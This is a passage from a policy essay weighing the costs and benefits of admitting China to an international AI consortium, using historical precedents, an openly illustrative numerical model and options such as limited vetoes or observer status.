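That result depends on where one draws the line, because UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to all and scored +1. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote before the signing, so they had to rely on China's early statements. Their scores describe WAICO's purpose but cannot establish why China founded it.

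Exclusion is at most one of China's motives for founding WAICO. Western-led groups such as the G7 leave China out, but it had already attended the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, and signed its declaration. It also takes part in the UN's work on AI, which is open to every country.

China also wants to lead on AI and to gain influence in developing countries, and a seat in somebody else's consortium would not satisfy either motive. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. The government has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, and cooperation centres with six regional groups (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Officials who learn on Chinese systems may later buy them.

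American export controls may provoke China more than the lack of a seat does. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary on the signing, contrasts the organisation with American controls on chips and model weights, which China regards as an attempt to preserve technological dominance. If the controls are the provocation, admission would remove it only if the members also agreed to sell China chips. The United States instead tightened its chip rules in November 2026.

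### Would a seat end China's own programme?

China's record in other large technology projects suggests that it would not.

| International project | China's place in it | China's own programme |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Joined in 1977 | First communications satellite in a fixed position above the equator, 1984 |
| Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system | Became a partner in 2003 | First BeiDou navigation satellites in 2000, worldwide service in 2020 |
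| ITER | Signed the agreement in 2006 | EAST, an experimental fusion reactor, working since 2006 |
| International Space Station | Never a member | Tiangong, complete in 2022 |

China built its own system in all four cases. It got less out of Galileo than it had hoped, which may have encouraged it to expand BeiDou, but the first BeiDou satellites were already in orbit when China joined Galileo.

None of these projects required its members to give up national programmes, and the United States and Europe kept theirs too. China's programmes might also have been larger without membership, but nobody can observe that. So the table is good evidence about a consortium that builds AI while its members build their own, but weaker evidence about one that forbids them to.

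A consortium that forbade national programmes would have to check that they had stopped. China had more than 6,200 AI companies in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and its armed forces have their own uses for the technology. Without inspectors, the other members could not tell whether China had ended its programme after joining or continued it in secret. The United States would have to accept the same inspections.

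### When would China's veto do harm?

The answer depends on what happens by default when a member objects. Suppose safety testers discover that models just below the permitted size can help people make biological weapons, and the consortium's staff want to lower the limit within two weeks. If the old limit stays in force when China objects, developers may legally continue training such models. The delay would be harmful even if China honestly doubted the test results and agreed to the lower limit after six months.

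If China instead vetoes an American company's request to train a much larger model, or the United States vetoes a Chinese request, the ban stays. A government that fears a race has reason to want these vetoes, whether it distrusts Beijing or Washington, because they require the leading powers to agree before either takes a larger risk.

In a consortium that builds AI, a deadlock over the budget or the next model stops only the joint project. If China also has its own programme, that programme gains on the consortium during every month of deadlock. A member that keeps a rival programme therefore has more to gain from blocking decisions. In the worst case, the other members would give China a veto in order to end its rival programme, and the programme would continue anyway.

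### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. The founders should admit China if

(*r*_out − *r*_in) × *L* > *q* × *C*

where *r*_out and *r*_in are the chances of a rival Chinese programme with China outside and inside, *L* is the cost of such a programme to the other members, *q* is the chance that China blocks a decision they need, and *C* is the cost of that. The left side is what they gain from less rivalry and the right side is what they lose through the veto.

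Suppose, using invented numbers, that *r*_out is 0.8, *L* is 100, *q* is 0.4 and *C* is 50. If giving China a seat cuts the chance of a rival programme to 0.5, the expected benefit of admission is 30 and the expected harm is 20, so the founders should admit it. If the chance falls only to 0.7, the benefit is 10 and the harm is still 20, so they should not. They would be indifferent at 0.6.

*q* is fixed in the model, but a China with its own programme would probably block more. Suppose it would block a needed decision half the time with a programme and 30 per cent of the time without one. With *r*_in at 0.5, the average chance of a block is 0.4, as before. With *r*_in at 0.7, it rises to 0.44, and admission loses by 10 to 22.

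Some of China's objections would help in a body meant to restrain all its members. Suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that China blocks a reckless loosening of the rules that the others would have passed, and that this avoids a harm of 60. The expected benefit is 18, which reduces the veto's net harm from 22 to 4. The benefit of admission, at 10, is then greater than that harm, even though China will probably keep a rival programme.

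Nobody knows the real values, and a different guess about *L* alone could reverse any of these results, but they help show what to debate. For a consortium that builds AI, the main question is how much giving China a seat would lower the chance or size of a rival programme. The record in space and fusion suggests it would not lower either by much. For a body that restrains AI, the main question is whether the charter can separate China's harmful objections from its useful ones.

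### The case for full admission

The strongest reason to admit China is that limits on AI would fail without it. Chinese developers are months behind the best American ones, and they release many of their models for anyone to download. If the consortium's members slowed down and China did not, the members would lose their lead and the danger would remain. China would be unlikely to accept strict limits and foreign inspectors under rules that its main rival could rewrite.

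Full membership would also give the other members a legal right to carry out inspections in China, which they lack now. Inspectors who could count chips in declared Chinese data centres would learn more than outsiders can, and a shared staff could investigate an accident soon after it happened.

Admitting China could also spare other countries from having to choose between it and the United States. At the Shanghai conference in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that every nation needs a seat at the table. Brazil and Indonesia have signed WAICO's agreement and also trade heavily with the United States and its allies. They would find it easier to follow common rules if China and the United States had both accepted those rules.

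China has at least asked for cooperation. At a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up nothing by making such statements, and a country with fewer advanced chips benefits more than its rival from a joint slowdown. But a government that wants an agreement for selfish reasons can still keep it.

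### The case for exclusion

China's AI chips lag far behind American ones, which is the best argument for keeping China out of a joint project to build AI. If the consortium shared its data centres with China, it would give away an advantage that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have spent years protecting. But China would have little reason to close its own programme if it joined without access to them.

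Protecting secrets is a related problem. In April 2026 the United States accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories, and a Chinese spokesperson called the claims "utterly groundless" (CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026)). Whoever is right, American companies would be reluctant to store their model weights where Chinese staff could access them. A copy of the weights can't be taken back and would let China run the model without having to train it again.

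The numbers above leave out the loss from leaked secrets. If that expected loss is 15, admission's advantage of 10 in the first example becomes a disadvantage of 5. The loss would be much smaller in a body that only restrains AI, because its inspectors need to know how many chips a site has and how large its training runs are, not how to build the models.

A mistaken admission would also be hard to correct. The founders of an AI consortium could avoid Wassenaar's problem by denying an accused member a vote on its own suspension. But if China were expelled, it would keep whatever it had learned, and if the consortium were a treaty on limits, China would no longer be bound by them. Admitting a country later is much easier than undoing its admission, so it is safer for founders to wait when they are unsure.

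A rival programme becomes harder to stop once it has staff, factories and political backing, which is a reason not to wait. China's AI programme already has all three, so that reason is weaker than it would have been ten years ago.

### Middle courses

Founders can also give China only part of what a full seat includes. The table applies the same invented numbers to three kinds of seat, with *r*_out at 0.8, *L* at 100 and *C* at 50.

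| China's place | *r*_in | *q* | Gain from less rivalry | Cost of blocking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full seat with a general veto | 0.50 | 0.40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Seat with a limited veto | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Observer | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that the less power China gets, the more reason it has to keep its own programme. The limited veto has the best result because it gives up a third of the gain but avoids three-quarters of the loss. If China regarded a limited veto as no better than observer status, *r*_in would be 0.75 for both, and the limited veto would gain nothing.

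China could be admitted as an observer, able to attend meetings and read safety findings but not vote. This would suit a consortium that builds AI and wants to reassure outsiders that it is not preparing an attack, but it would not bind China. The nearest precedent is the Missile Technology Control Regime. China promised to follow it in part without being a member, and the United States continued to accuse Chinese firms of missile-related sales.

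China could join in stages, first reporting accidents, then accepting inspections, and getting a vote after some years of compliance. The founders would need to let a large majority approve each step, because under consensus any one of them could block China indefinitely, as China has blocked India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China would have to obey rules it had not helped to write in return for a promise that a later American president might break. The early stages would therefore have to bring benefits of their own, such as access to safety research.

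**Limited vetoes.** China and the United States could each have a veto over any loosening of the limits, but neither could block an emergency tightening, a staff appointment or the annual budget. It would be hard to decide whether some changes loosen or tighten the limits. For example, a switch from limiting the size of training runs to limiting what models can do might be stricter for one country's developers and looser for another's. The founders could adopt the OPCW's two-thirds vote for settling such disputes. Both powers would still be reluctant to let other members halt their industries in an emergency. They would accept an emergency limit more readily if it applied equally to everyone and expired after, say, six months unless a large majority renewed it.

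**A separate agreement between blocs.** The United States and its allies could run a consortium, China could run its own programme, and the two sides could negotiate rules for both. China would have no vote on the allied consortium's budget or models, but both sides would have to agree to any common rule. In the comparison, such an agreement lowers *L* instead of *r*_in. If the rival programme is as likely as before but common safety rules reduce the loss from it from 100 to 85, the members gain 12 without granting China a veto over their own work.

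The two governments have already taken some steps of this kind. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

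These are promises to talk and statements of principle, not limits that inspectors could check. At the same Shenzhen meeting, President Trump rejected global rules that he said could constrain AI. An American government with this view would be unlikely to join a consortium with real powers over its companies, with or without China. But the Trump administration reached some agreements with Beijing the same week it tightened chip controls, which suggests that the two sides can make narrow bargains while they compete. A separate agreement also leaves room for a deeper one later.

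### Where the comparison with Wassenaar fails

Russia's veto in Wassenaar has done limited damage because the other members could adopt controls without Russia ("Wassenaar minus one"), as the Dutch and Japanese did over chipmaking equipment. An allied consortium that builds AI could also act without China, since the allies have the chips and do not need its consent. This would not work for a treaty to restrain AI, because if China blocked a stricter limit, the other members could slow their own developers but not China's.

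What happens during a deadlock may also differ between an AI consortium and an export control regime. If an AI treaty keeps large training runs illegal until members agree otherwise, a Chinese veto would sometimes protect the consortium's purpose, whereas Russia's veto over new export controls almost never protects the regime's.

Wassenaar is a poor guide to both the veto and the provocation. Its founders did not plan for a hostile member, but the founders of an AI consortium would know that China was a rival and would have strong reason to settle the rules on suspension, budgets and emergency powers before it joined. Russia also had no plan for a competing export control regime that membership might have prevented. The other members would lose little if Russia left, whereas China could leave an AI treaty and build the systems it forbids.

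Wassenaar members exchange information about export controls and sales, not the technology itself. In a joint AI laboratory, China's access to the technology could do more damage than its veto, and no voting rule would prevent that damage.
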